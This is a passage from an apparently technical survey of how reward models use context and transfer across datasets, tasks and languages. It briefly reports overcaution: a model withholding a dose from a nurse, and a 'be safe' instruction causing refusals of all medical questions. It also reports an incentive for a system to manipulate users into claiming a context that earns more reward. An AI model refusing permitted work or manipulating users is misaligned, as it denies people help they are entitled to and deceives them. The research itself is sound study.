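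Developers can infer from a wide range that hidden context matters for a response, but not which context applies. A cautious model of this kind would therefore withhold the dose from both the nurse and the stranger.

### Dividing the error in two

To treat the nurse and the stranger differently, a model has to work out the context and then judge the responses in it. Pitis and colleagues derive a bound that separates the errors from these two steps. They take the true difference between two responses to be an average over contexts, which is the quantity that ordinary preference training can get wrong. Let Δ_z be the true difference in context z and p_z the probability of that context given the prompt. Let D_z and q_z be the model's estimates of the two. Then:

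error ≤ sum of p_z × |Δ_z − D_z| + sum of |D_z| × |p_z − q_z|

The first sum measures the model's error in scoring responses within each context. The second measures its error in estimating how likely each context is, and this error counts for more when a lot depends on the context. Suppose a model correctly scores the detailed answer at +1 in some contexts and −10 in others, but assumes a 70/30 mix of those contexts when the true mix is 50/50. The first sum is 0 and the second is 1 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.2. The actual error is also 2.2, since the model's average is −2.3 and the true average is −4.5.

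If there is one true context and the developer states it, the second sum disappears, leaving only the first. Suppose the detailed answer's true value in the hospital is +1, and the model estimates its value at +0.8 for a hospital and −9 for the public. If the model mistakes a nurse for a member of the public, its error is 10. Adding the word "hospital" to the input reduces the error to 0.2, provided the model uses the word.

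How specific the context should be is a separate choice. With no context, every mistake is in judging the responses. If the context names the better response, the judgment is trivial, but finding that context is as hard as the original problem. Pitis and colleagues suggest that a useful context lies between these extremes and applies to many comparisons. Their bound also does not establish that averaging over contexts is the right aim; a hospital, for example, might reasonably reject an answer that is excellent on average but occasionally fatal.

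### A dataset of reversed preferences

It is hard to tell from ordinary preference data whether a reward model uses a stated context, because one response is often better in every likely context. Pitis and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which each prompt and pair of responses comes with two contexts, one that makes the first response better and one that makes the second better. A model that ignores the context gets half of the comparisons right.

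One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response discusses nutrition and history, and the second discusses sales and supply chains. The context is a written criterion in one version of the dataset, such as a preference for verified nutritional facts, and a scenario in the other, such as a student writing for a nutrition class. GPT-4 Turbo generated the data, which has 10,167 paired samples for training and 1,000 for testing. In a check of 100 samples from each version, people agreed with the labels on 97% of the criteria and 95% of the scenarios.

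| Model | Accuracy with criterion | Accuracy with scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7 billion parameters | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Same model after training on reversed preferences | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |

Without context, all of these models scored between 49% and 52%. Adding a single sentence therefore had a large effect even on models without special training. The models did better with criteria than with scenarios, probably because a criterion states the feature that matters, which the model has to infer from a scenario.

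The researchers designed the comparisons to be easy to judge once the context was known, and the special training used the same kind of data. A fairer test of that training is Multifaceted Bench, a dataset from another group in which the context is a general instruction to the chatbot. There the training raised accuracy with context from 67.9% to 78.7%, so the improvement in using context carried over to new data, though accuracy was no longer near-perfect.

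Models sometimes failed to follow even blunt instructions. Pitis and colleagues added a criterion to existing comparisons stating that the aim was to collect bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that followed it would disagree with most of the original labels. On one dataset, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model still agreed with 86.5% of them, down from 88.3% without the criterion. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with only 30.9%, so it had largely reversed its verdicts. Llama's result resembles that of the harm classifiers that kept their learned standard when a policy redefined "unsafe".

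### Inferring the context from requests and past choices

Users rarely write a criterion for every request, so a practical system often has to infer what they want. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 items covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each item has four responses that differ in style, for example in how formal, detailed or technical they are. For each response, a language model wrote a request that only that response suits. In an item about armed robbery, one request is for a precise legal definition and another is for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Each request also has two paraphrases, which are used to test whether the wording alone changes the ranking.

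A reward model that ignored the request and always ranked the four responses in the same order would pick the right one 25% of the time and get 50% of the pairwise comparisons right. The table shows three of the 24 model configurations that Zhou and Li tested. The last column gives the share of requests for which all three wordings produced the same ranking.

| Model | Best of four | Pairwise accuracy | Same ranking for all three wordings |
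|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank the list | 49.27% | 69.77% | 16.34% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 49.16% | 69.97% | 57.95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked to rank the list | 46.75% | 67.83% | 10.08% |

Even the best configuration picked the wrong response about half the time. Size alone did not help much, since the Skywork model, with about 8 billion parameters, nearly matched one with 235 billion. Skywork produces ordinary numerical scores and was far more consistent than the two large models that wrote out a ranking. A developer who looked only at the best-of-four column would miss this difference.

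These results concern style more than values. The items are all in English, language models wrote both the requests and the responses, and the researchers filtered out wrong answers and refusals. Some of the errors may also be on items where careful people would disagree about the most suitable response. But if reward models often miss a preference for plain language when the request implies it, developers have little reason to assume the models will notice subtler cues, such as signs that a reader is in distress.

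A user's past choices can also supply context. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label their test data from the viewpoint of five invented users. Their specially trained model matched an average of 52.8% of these labels without a description of the user and 80.3% with the true description. It matched 76.2% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the description after seeing 32 of the user's choices, so a short summary recovered most of the benefit.

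A simpler method is to paste the user's past choices into the model's input, with labels showing which responses the user chose. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether reward models trained this way use the labels. They swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in the user's history and left the text unchanged. The new history describes someone with the opposite tastes, so many predictions ought to reverse. On average, only 14.05% of the previously correct predictions changed.

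On one dataset, including the history raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, so the models had not ignored it, but accuracy on new comparisons reached only 53%. The researchers suspect that the models used shortcuts, such as recognising a user from earlier questions, instead of learning what the user liked. With accuracy so close to chance, many of the correct predictions must have been lucky guesses, so the low rate of reversal partly reflects a general failure to learn the task.

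Wang, Zhao and colleagues then built a method that adjusts some of the network's weights after each past choice:

new weights = old weights + η × v × (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ

Here k_chosen and k_rejected are lists of numbers representing the two responses, v is a direction associated with higher reward, and η is the step size. Swapping the labels reverses every adjustment. With this method, 77.81% of the correct predictions changed after the swap.

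That figure is partly built in, since the formula makes the model sensitive to the labels. Accuracy on new comparisons is better evidence that the method works. With a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters, it rose from 53.3% to 75.4% on one dataset, from 60.5% to 64.0% on the second and from 51.1% to 61.3% on the third. The researchers tested only this model and one with a billion parameters, and the users were artificial. Larger models may make better use of labels in their input, as GPT-4 Turbo did with written criteria.

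### Standards for roles

Even with a description of the context, the model must still infer which standard applies. Developers can also state the standard. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that raters already apply one. When developers ask how well a response follows instructions, raters judge it by that standard, much as Geach's speaker judges a knife as a knife. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a reward model built from such judgments can guide behaviour in the same context but is unlikely to generalise beyond it.

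Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with norms for its social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A hospital's reference tool and a public chatbot would then have different norms, and developers would not have to find one set of preferences underlying both. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant, who does not presume to know what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person and refuses to harm others.

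A role supplies some of the missing context without requiring facts about each user. If only staff use the hospital's tool, the role alone may be enough to establish that a full answer is better. Roles are less informative for a public chatbot, because the same role covers a pharmacist, a worried parent and a person in crisis. Developers also have to decide what a good assistant does when parts of the ideal conflict, such as respect for a person's autonomy and concern for their safety.

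Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are cautious about simply adding the context to the reward. Suppose the highest available reward is 5 when the user is a nurse and 2 when the user is a member of the public. A system that maximises its total reward over a long period would gain by persuading users to say they are nurses. The researchers call this an incentive to manipulate the context. They think it matters less for systems with a narrow scope, and suggest designing broader systems to have no preference between contexts. How to do this at scale is still unclear.

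### Rubrics and the words in them

The criteria in Pitis and colleagues' dataset are one-line rubrics for scoring a response. The researchers also tested how written context helps on two existing collections, HHH and Reward Bench, which cover subjects such as honesty, safety and reasoning. They wrote a context for each part of both collections. With this context, their specially trained model improved from 88.7% to 91.9% on HHH and from 83.8% to 87.1% on Reward Bench. GPT-4 Turbo's scores hardly changed on either.

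The gains are small compared with those on the reversed preferences, probably because one response is clearly better even without a rubric in most of these comparisons. On a third dataset, real conversations from the website Chatbot Arena, the trained model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1% when it was given a context that GPT-4 had guessed for each comparison. It reached 90.9% when GPT-4 could see which response the user had preferred before writing the context. That figure shows how much a well-chosen context could help, but it is not a realistic estimate, because the context may reveal the answer.

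Like a safety policy, a rubric contains evaluative words that need interpretation. Raters in a hospital and raters for a public chatbot, for example, may disagree about what counts as "excessive caution" in a medical answer. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to representing values as plain text. They imagine a student asking for the answers to a take-home exam from a chatbot instructed to be helpful. That instruction could justify giving the answers so that the student passes, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers.

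Adding text can create new problems. If the developer responds to harmful advice by adding "but be safe", the chatbot may start refusing all medical questions. According to Edelman and colleagues, how a system behaves under two principles does not predict how it will behave when a third is added. Zhou and Li's results also give the objection some support, because even the Skywork model ranked the responses identically for all three wordings of a request only 58% of the time. Its rankings therefore depended on phrasing as well as on the preference expressed.

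One reply is that a standard can be useful even if applying it takes judgment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on particularism and generalism points out about principles. Some particularists influenced by Wittgenstein hold that no rule fully captures how to apply any concept. If they are right, even "states the maximum daily dose" needs interpretation, and the objection applies to all words, not only evaluative ones. But people agree about some words much more than others, and a rubric helps if its terms are more stable than the word it replaces.

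Suppose a hospital replaces "helpful" with three criteria: the answer states the maximum dose, gives the spacing between doses, and shows appropriate concern for a reader at risk. Nurses and chatbot raters might agree on 98% of answers for the first two criteria but only 70% for the third. The rubric separates their disagreement about concern from the criteria on which they nearly always agree, though it doesn't resolve that disagreement. The hospital can then collect examples for the third criterion alone, or decide that it doesn't apply to a tool for staff.

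This reply works best when a standard breaks down into parts that people can judge separately. It works less well for tact or cruelty, if those concepts are as hard to describe as McDowell thought. It also works less well for qualities that affect each other, such as a joke's humour and its cruelty.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", a term borrowed partly from the philosophy of thick concepts. These models would record the reasons for a value, its links to other values and the social practices that support it. The researchers do not conclude that developers should return to bare preferences, which record what people chose but not why. They compare plain text unfavourably with law, where precedents and established procedures help judges apply general words to new cases.

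In one method, Klingefjord and colleagues ask people what they would pay attention to in a difficult choice, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Asking which advice the chatbot should give would divide people, and asking for their values might produce slogans such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice". Asking what they would pay attention to may instead lead them to consider whether the reply is kind or supportive. "Kind" and "supportive" are still thick words, so a model would have to learn how to apply them.

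Recording reasons could help a standard carry over to new settings. If a rule against giving exam answers is recorded with its purpose, to help students learn, a model has grounds for giving the same answers to a teacher preparing a marking guide, which it would not have from the rule alone or the students' preference pairs alone. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Researchers could test it by training one reward model on rules alone and another on the same rules with their reasons, then comparing the two on cases where following the rule would defeat its purpose.

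## Moving reward models between datasets and tasks

In one of the first tests of zero-shot transfer, Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and applied it to summaries of news articles. They reported in *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) that it transferred well. A summariser they trained with Reddit judgments alone wrote news summaries nearly as good as the reference ones. News writing is more formal, but in both settings a good summary keeps the main points of a longer text, so the standard probably changed little.

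In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained one reward model mainly on helpfulness comparisons and another mainly on harmlessness comparisons, then tested each on the other's data. Both did much worse than chance. A model that could not tell the new responses apart would score about 50%. A score far below that means the model detects something that raters of the new data tended to judge the other way, such as help with a dangerous request. This suggests that raters judged the two datasets by different standards.

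Length may also have contributed. According to Le and colleagues, the preferred response is the longer one in 59% of Bai and colleagues' helpfulness pairs but only 43% of their harmlessness pairs. A model that always chose the longer response, without detecting help or harm, would therefore score above chance on the helpfulness pairs and below chance on the harmlessness pairs.

### From Python to US history

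A reward model can transfer surprisingly well between very different subjects. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested 69 combinations of source and target datasets. In each preference pair, one response follows the instruction and the other does not. Their main reward model was built from LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters. After training on Python programming instructions, it picked the right response to 84% of questions about US history. This was 87% of the accuracy it could reach by training on history questions, which implies an accuracy of about 97% with that training.

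The researchers then wrote cases in which following the instruction conflicts with a quality that usually accompanies doing so. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without answering in capitals, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the forbidden answer higher. They also tended to favour answers that repeated common human misconceptions, and accurate answers when the instruction was to give inaccurate ones.

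The standard is the same in all these tests, and a person can easily see which response meets it, so the models' errors are failures to recognize that response. The models were capable of making the distinction, since training on target data usually brought their accuracy close to 100%. The errors arose because the ordinary training data, like the pairs of kitchen knives, fitted several rules equally well, including "follow the instruction".

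To find out what the models had learned instead, Clymer and colleagues compared them with a baseline that uses no preference training. It chooses the response that is easier for the original language model to predict, which favours text resembling what is found on the internet. The reward models agreed with this baseline on 70% of the target examples but with the correct answer on only 66%. Across the 69 moves, their accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with the baseline's.

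The researchers found only a weak correlation (0.2) between how well predictability works as a cue in the training data and how closely the model's errors match the baseline's. The correlation should be stronger if the model were simply continuing to use a cue it had learned in training. The researchers suggest instead that training most easily picks up features common in internet text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner, though they call their evidence for this weak.

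Larger models did better on the ordinary moves but no better, on average, on the crafted cases. The researchers tried seven training methods on 15 of the hardest moves, and the best method still scored close to or below chance on six. The 84% may also be somewhat too high, because ChatGPT wrote many of the rejected responses. A model could have learned to recognise ChatGPT's deliberately poor answers on Python and then done the same on history.

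### Six datasets called helpful or harmless

Le and colleagues moved reward models between datasets that share an evaluative label. The helpfulness datasets are Anthropic Helpful (from Bai and colleagues), HelpSteer3 (from Wang and colleagues) and UltraFeedback (with ratings from GPT-4). The harmlessness datasets are Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF (which compares safer with less safe responses) and RAIL (which uses several criteria for responsible AI).

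The tables show the accuracy of reward models trained on the datasets' original labels. Each row is a training set and each column is a test set. The reward models are all built from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters.

| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
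| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

| Trained on | Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

A model trained on HelpSteer3 gets 61.0% of the Anthropic Helpful pairs right, compared with 72.6% for a model trained on Anthropic Helpful. The first model's advantage over chance is therefore about half the second's.

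Part of this loss may occur because the texts look so different that the model fails to recognize good responses. The preferred response averages 389 tokens (words or word fragments) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. But there is also some evidence that the standards differ. The model trained on HelpSteer3 agrees with Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers about as often as the researchers themselves did (63%). A model that reaches 72.6% agreement has apparently learned patterns in the crowdworkers' choices that outsiders do not share. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples.

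### Why harmlessness transfers unevenly

A reward model trained on Anthropic Harmless gets 92.6% of PKU-SafeRLHF's test pairs right, but a model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF gets only 64.9% right on Anthropic Harmless. The difference is mostly because Anthropic Harmless is a harder test set. Even a model trained on it gets only 72.5% of its test pairs right, whereas all three models reach at least 89% on PKU-SafeRLHF. It is fairer to compare each transferred model with one trained on the target dataset. On that comparison, the PKU-SafeRLHF model scores 7.7 points lower on Anthropic Harmless and 9.9 points lower on RAIL.

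In the other direction, the model trained on RAIL beats the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF by 7.2 points on PKU-SafeRLHF's own test. It matches 96.5% of the test labels, so the standard it learned rarely conflicts with them, and a difference in standard can't explain the gap. The weakness must lie in what a model learns from PKU-SafeRLHF's training pairs.

Other results from the same experiments support this. When Le and colleagues replaced the original training labels with a smaller model's judgments, accuracy on the PKU-SafeRLHF test rose from 89.3% to 90.8%. It reached 93.9% when the smaller model chose the labels using reasons that the larger model had written from a set of principles. Replacing accurate and informative labels should have lowered accuracy, so the original labels may contain more errors than the test labels, or they may reward a cue that works less well on the test.

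The researchers repeated all the moves with a Qwen model of similar size. Across both models and all 24 moves, training on the source instead of the target lowered the score by an average of 5.22 points. The average loss was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. All four moves to PKU-SafeRLHF produced gains, and without them the average loss for harmlessness is 5.9. Six datasets are too few to establish that judgments of harm generally carry over more easily than judgments of helpfulness.

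### Staying close to the original language model

Training on one dataset can damage general abilities that a language model already had. To limit this, Le and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model:

loss = preference loss + λ × distance

The distance is the average squared difference between the numbers in the new model's hidden representation of a response and those in the original model's. If the original numbers are 1.0 and 2.0 and the new ones are 1.2 and 1.6, the squared differences are 0.04 and 0.16, and the distance is their average, 0.10. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers call the method representation anchoring.

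They tested anchoring in a setting meant to resemble the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors. A small model learned from half of the labelled data, then relabelled the other half to train a larger model. When the larger Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 in this way, its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful was 54.4% without anchoring and 61.2% with anchoring, close to the 61.0% it reached with the original labels.

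Anchoring also helped in a more practical test, where the reward model had to pick the best of four UltraFeedback responses. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. A Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 chose correctly 45.2% of the time without anchoring and 48.9% with it. For models trained on UltraFeedback itself, the figures were 53.6% and 55.5%.

The method did not always help. For the Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3, accuracy on Anthropic Helpful fell from 59.4% to 56.8%. Changing the penalty's strength or the layer it applied to did not prevent the drop. The lightest penalty tested generally worked best, probably because a heavier one keeps the model from learning the preference task.

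Anchoring can't teach the model a new standard without labels from the target. On average, it narrowed the gap with a model trained on the target from 6.37 points to 5.45. The remaining gap could come from different standards or from recognition failures that anchoring doesn't fix.

Le and colleagues' tests change the prompts, response styles, rating procedures and policies all at once, so narrower moves would help to separate the causes. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) includes a narrower move, from questions on Reddit's AskEngineers forum to questions on AskCulinary. The subject changes, but the format stays the same and Reddit users supply the preferences in both. The study also includes a move from cybercrime to violence and physical harm within one safety dataset.

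### Reward models built from word probabilities

How developers calculate the score also affects transfer. Instead of adding a scoring layer to a language model, they can take the score from the model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β × ln[π(y given x) ÷ π₀(y given x)]

Here π₀ is the probability that the original language model assigns to response y after prompt x, π is the probability after training, and β is a positive constant. A response that has become twice as probable scores β × ln 2. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to RLHF, trains a model of this kind.

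Razin and colleagues compared probability-based reward models with ordinary ones trained on the same data. In a simple experiment, the preferred responses expressed agreement with a statement, using words such as "yes" and "sure", and the rejected ones used "no" and "never". Both kinds of model learned this distinction perfectly. When the researchers changed the wording to phrases such as "certainly" and "not really", the ordinary models were still right every time, but the probability-based ones were right only about 2% of the time.

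The mathematics of training explains the difference. Suppose training changes only the scoring weights of an ordinary reward model. One training step on a preference pair then changes the score of a new response by an amount proportional to

⟨h_new, h_preferred − h_rejected⟩

where each h is the hidden representation of a response. If "certainly" has a representation closer to that of "yes" than to that of "no", its score rises when a rater prefers "yes". In a probability-based model, making "yes" more probable takes probability away from other words that could have appeared in the same place. One of these is "certainly", so its score can fall even though it means the same thing.

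The researchers then trained both kinds of model on ordinary chat data from UltraFeedback and, separately, on correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems from the RewardMATH dataset. The table gives averages over six language models with one to eight billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Ordinary | Probability-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
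| Chat | Paraphrases of those responses | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | Maths from RewardBench | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Maths | New problems from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat | 48.7% | 47.5% |

The loss on paraphrases is a failure of recognition, because the paraphrases keep the meaning of the originals. The ordinary models' failure when they move from chat to RewardBench maths is also at least partly a failure of recognition. The probability-based models learned from the same chat labels and got 73.7% of the same maths pairs right, so those labels did not prevent a model from judging maths.

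The move from maths to chat is harder to interpret. Chat raters care about tone and completeness as well as accuracy, so the standards differ, but a correct answer is usually better than an incorrect one in either setting. A model that had learned to recognise correctness in general should therefore do better than chance on chat. The models trained on maths did not, so they had probably learned something specific to maths solutions. Each test set had only 200 pairs, although the averages combine 18 training runs.

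### Maths graders in law and philosophy

Some reward models, called process reward models, grade each step of a solution instead of the whole response. Developers train most of them on maths. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several on college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects.

For each question, a language model wrote 16 solutions. The grader gave every step a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers used the lowest step score as the solution's weight. They then added up the weights of the solutions that reached each answer. Suppose three solutions reach answer A, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two reach answer B, with weights of 0.9 and 0.8. A wins a simple majority vote, but B wins the weighted vote by 1.7 to 0.7. A good grader should make the weighted vote more accurate than the simple one.

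| Subject | Simple vote | Vote weighted by Qwen's maths grader | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 62.40% | 67.20% | 4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53% | 61.47% | 2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | 60.67% | 2.00 |
| Law | 35.93% | 36.28% | 0.35 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | 45.17% | 0.34 |

Each subject has about 150 questions, so the gains in law and philosophy are about half a question each, and the gain in maths is about seven.

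The researchers then trained a grader called VersaPRM on 84,098 solutions covering all the subjects. In a separate comparison on law, it improved on the simple vote by 7.9 points, compared with 1.3 points for Qwen's maths grader. New training data can help because they are more varied or because they look like the test questions. To separate these effects, Zeng and colleagues trained one grader on only the maths solutions in their data and another on an equally large random sample from all subjects. Both training sets used the test's format, but the grader trained on all subjects did better in maths and in the other subjects.

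This evidence mostly suggests that the grader fails to detect errors. The questions have fixed answers, and a step that misstates a law is wrong by much the same standard as one that misstates a theorem, but the grader needs legal knowledge to detect the mistake. A grader built from a language model specialised in maths also gained less from the varied data than one built from a general model, which the researchers attribute to the maths model's limited general knowledge.

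Knowledge of the answer mattered for the training labels too. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the labels and was given the correct answer. In a sample of solutions it had labelled correct, the researchers agreed with 83% of its verdicts. When they removed the answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from its instructions, they agreed with 7%.

Varied training data don't solve the whole problem. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trained a grader on multi-subject solutions with labels for every step, then asked it to find the first error in new solutions. The grader correctly located the first error in 77.1% of the solutions that contained one, but recognised only 36.4% of the error-free solutions as error-free. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels, because the solutions and labels come from a dataset by Zeng and colleagues, who estimate that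 only about 75% of its solutions are labelled correctly.

The standard for a good solution can also vary by field. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a correct final answer is an adequate training signal in mathematics but not in medicine, finance or science. A medical answer that is right for the wrong reasons can lead to harm, so the reasoning must be assessed separately. A grader that rewards only correct final answers would apply the wrong standard in these fields, even if it identified every correct answer.

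*ContextPRM* (2025) trains a grader to judge whether each step follows coherently from the previous ones, instead of whether the step is correct on its own. The aim is to use a standard that more subjects share. Graders trained this way on a single subject also worked well on others, and accuracy improved in subjects where maths graders had done poorly. However, coherence is only part of what makes a solution good, since a legal argument can follow logically from a statute that does not exist.

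### Long answers and the work of agents

Judging a long factual answer may require facts that are in neither the prompt nor the reward model's training data. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of long answers about Wikipedia topics, scientific research and medicine. A language model wrote one answer with access to a relevant document and the other without it. The researchers counted the answer written with the document as better.

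| Judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 27 billion parameters | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o with search tools | 62.8% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 54.2% |
| RM-R1 after training on similar pairs | 68.0% |
| OpenReward, 7 billion parameters, with tools and training on similar pairs | 91.3% |

GPT-4o improved when given search tools, which suggests that some of its errors were failures of recognition caused by missing facts. But RM-R1 improved even more after training on similar pairs, without any tools. It may have learned to detect signs that a writer had a document, whether or not the answer was more accurate.

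The medical pairs are another reason for caution, because DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with only 33% of their labels, or 34% with search tools. This is far below chance, so the model regularly preferred the answers written without the document. Those answers may have been convincing but wrong, or some may have been better, since the labels are based on how the answers were produced, not on a person's judgment of their quality. On two established benchmarks that Hu and colleagues did not build, OpenReward averaged 78.5%, compared with 78.1% for the best competing model of the same size.

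Reward models also have to judge agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as search engines and databases. The judge compares two whole records of messages, tool calls and results. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a test from such records in *Aligning Agents via Planning*. A record might end with a fluent answer that contradicts what the tool returned, and a judge that reads only the final answer would miss the mistake. Ordinary reward models, judges that write out their reasoning and general-purpose language models all had substantial difficulty, and accuracy fell sharply on long records.

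Two people who judged a sample of the same pairs agreed well, with scores of 0.71 on complex planning and 0.86 on refusals of unsafe requests, where 1 is perfect agreement. Since their verdicts are fairly consistent, the reward models seem to lose accuracy on longer records because they fail to recognize which one is better.

The written criteria also include new penalties for an agent that repeats a failed tool call unchanged, makes unnecessary calls, or refuses a harmful request only after starting to help. Preference pairs from ordinary chat rarely involve tool calls, so a reward model trained on them would have had little chance to learn how much such faults matter.

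Newer training methods have brought only modest improvements outside their training domains. *RM-OPD* (2026) trains specialist judges in three domains and combines them into one model. On a chat test outside those domains, the combined model scored 61.0%, compared with 59.4% for the original model and 58.1% for a model trained jointly on all three domains. On pairs of creative writing, the jointly trained model scored higher than the combined model, 67.7% to 65.0%.

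Giving judges tools has also had mixed results. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares judges that use tools with judges that only reason in writing. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge detects subtle errors when the style of the responses varies, only one tool-using judge was clearly better. On another benchmark, strong judges without tools matched or slightly beat the best judge with tools. Missing facts therefore probably explain fewer of the errors on these benchmarks than on long factual answers. The paper also warns that a high benchmark score may not predict whether a judge will help select better responses or train another model better.

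## Moving reward models between languages and cultures

A correct solution to an equation stays correct in Korean, so a reward model that ranks it above a wrong one in English should do the same with translations. By contrast, good advice about gifts can depend on local custom. Colleagues at a German workplace may expect the recipient of a farewell gift to open it on the spot, but advice to do so would be bad where people open gifts in private. A model can therefore pass a test of whether it recognises a familiar standard in a new language, such as one on translated equations, but fail a test of whether its ranking changes when the right answer changes, such as one on gift advice, or the reverse.

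### The same judgment in another language

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into four languages and trained a separate reward model on each version. They tested the models on translations of RewardBench, a standard English benchmark. The table gives results for models built from the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model.

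| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% |

The English-trained model did better in every language, and a second set of models built from Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. The largest gain was on reasoning in Chinese, from 52.6% to 79.3%. The main exception was ordinary chat in Chinese, where the English-trained model scored 54.7%, 14 points below the Chinese-trained model.

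Hong and colleagues found that training on English data disturbed the language model's hidden representations least, which fits Le and colleagues' results with anchoring. But the Chinese training pairs were machine translations, and errors in translated code or maths may have weakened the models trained on them. The result therefore shows that English preferences did better than their own translations, but not how they would compare with the choices of Chinese raters.

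In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy existing models lose outside English. They translated RewardBench with Google Translate, had people filter the translations, and reported scores for 22 languages. Models that write out a verdict lost 3% on average. Ordinary reward models, which output only a number, lost more than 8%, and the worst lost more than 13%.

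The gap has since narrowed. In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) ran newer models on both benchmarks. All of these models write out their reasoning.

| Model | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.0% | 84.5% |
| R3-14B, trained on English judgments only | 91.0% | 88.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3% | 89.1% |
| mR3-14B, trained on 72 languages | 90.8% | 89.2% |

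Ordinary reward models have improved too. The best one that Gureja and colleagues tested averaged about 77% on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports about 90% on the same languages for two newer and much larger models.

The most recent judges are even more consistent across languages. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) showed models multiple-choice questions, each with a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. On average across 22 other languages, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as in English 97.8% of the time. Jev, a much cheaper model that outputs a probability for each verdict, averaged 93.4% but fell to 77.5% in Yoruba. In languages with little training text, most of Jev's changed verdicts came from accepting wrong answers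 that it had rejected in English.

Only a year earlier, Fu and Liu had compared five judges across 25 languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports that they found an average agreement between languages of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. GPT-6.1 reached 0.95 on the same scale, though on different tasks.

### Scores that shift with the language

A reward model can rank translated pairs correctly and still treat languages unequally. Suppose it scores a good English answer −1 and a bad one −3, and scores their Ukrainian translations 3 and 1. It ranks the good answer higher in both languages, but a filter that accepts every score above 0 blocks both English answers and accepts both Ukrainian ones.

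In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the same content in 23 languages and found shifts of this kind in all eight. One reward model with eight billion parameters correctly ranked 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones. With the same score threshold for every language, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

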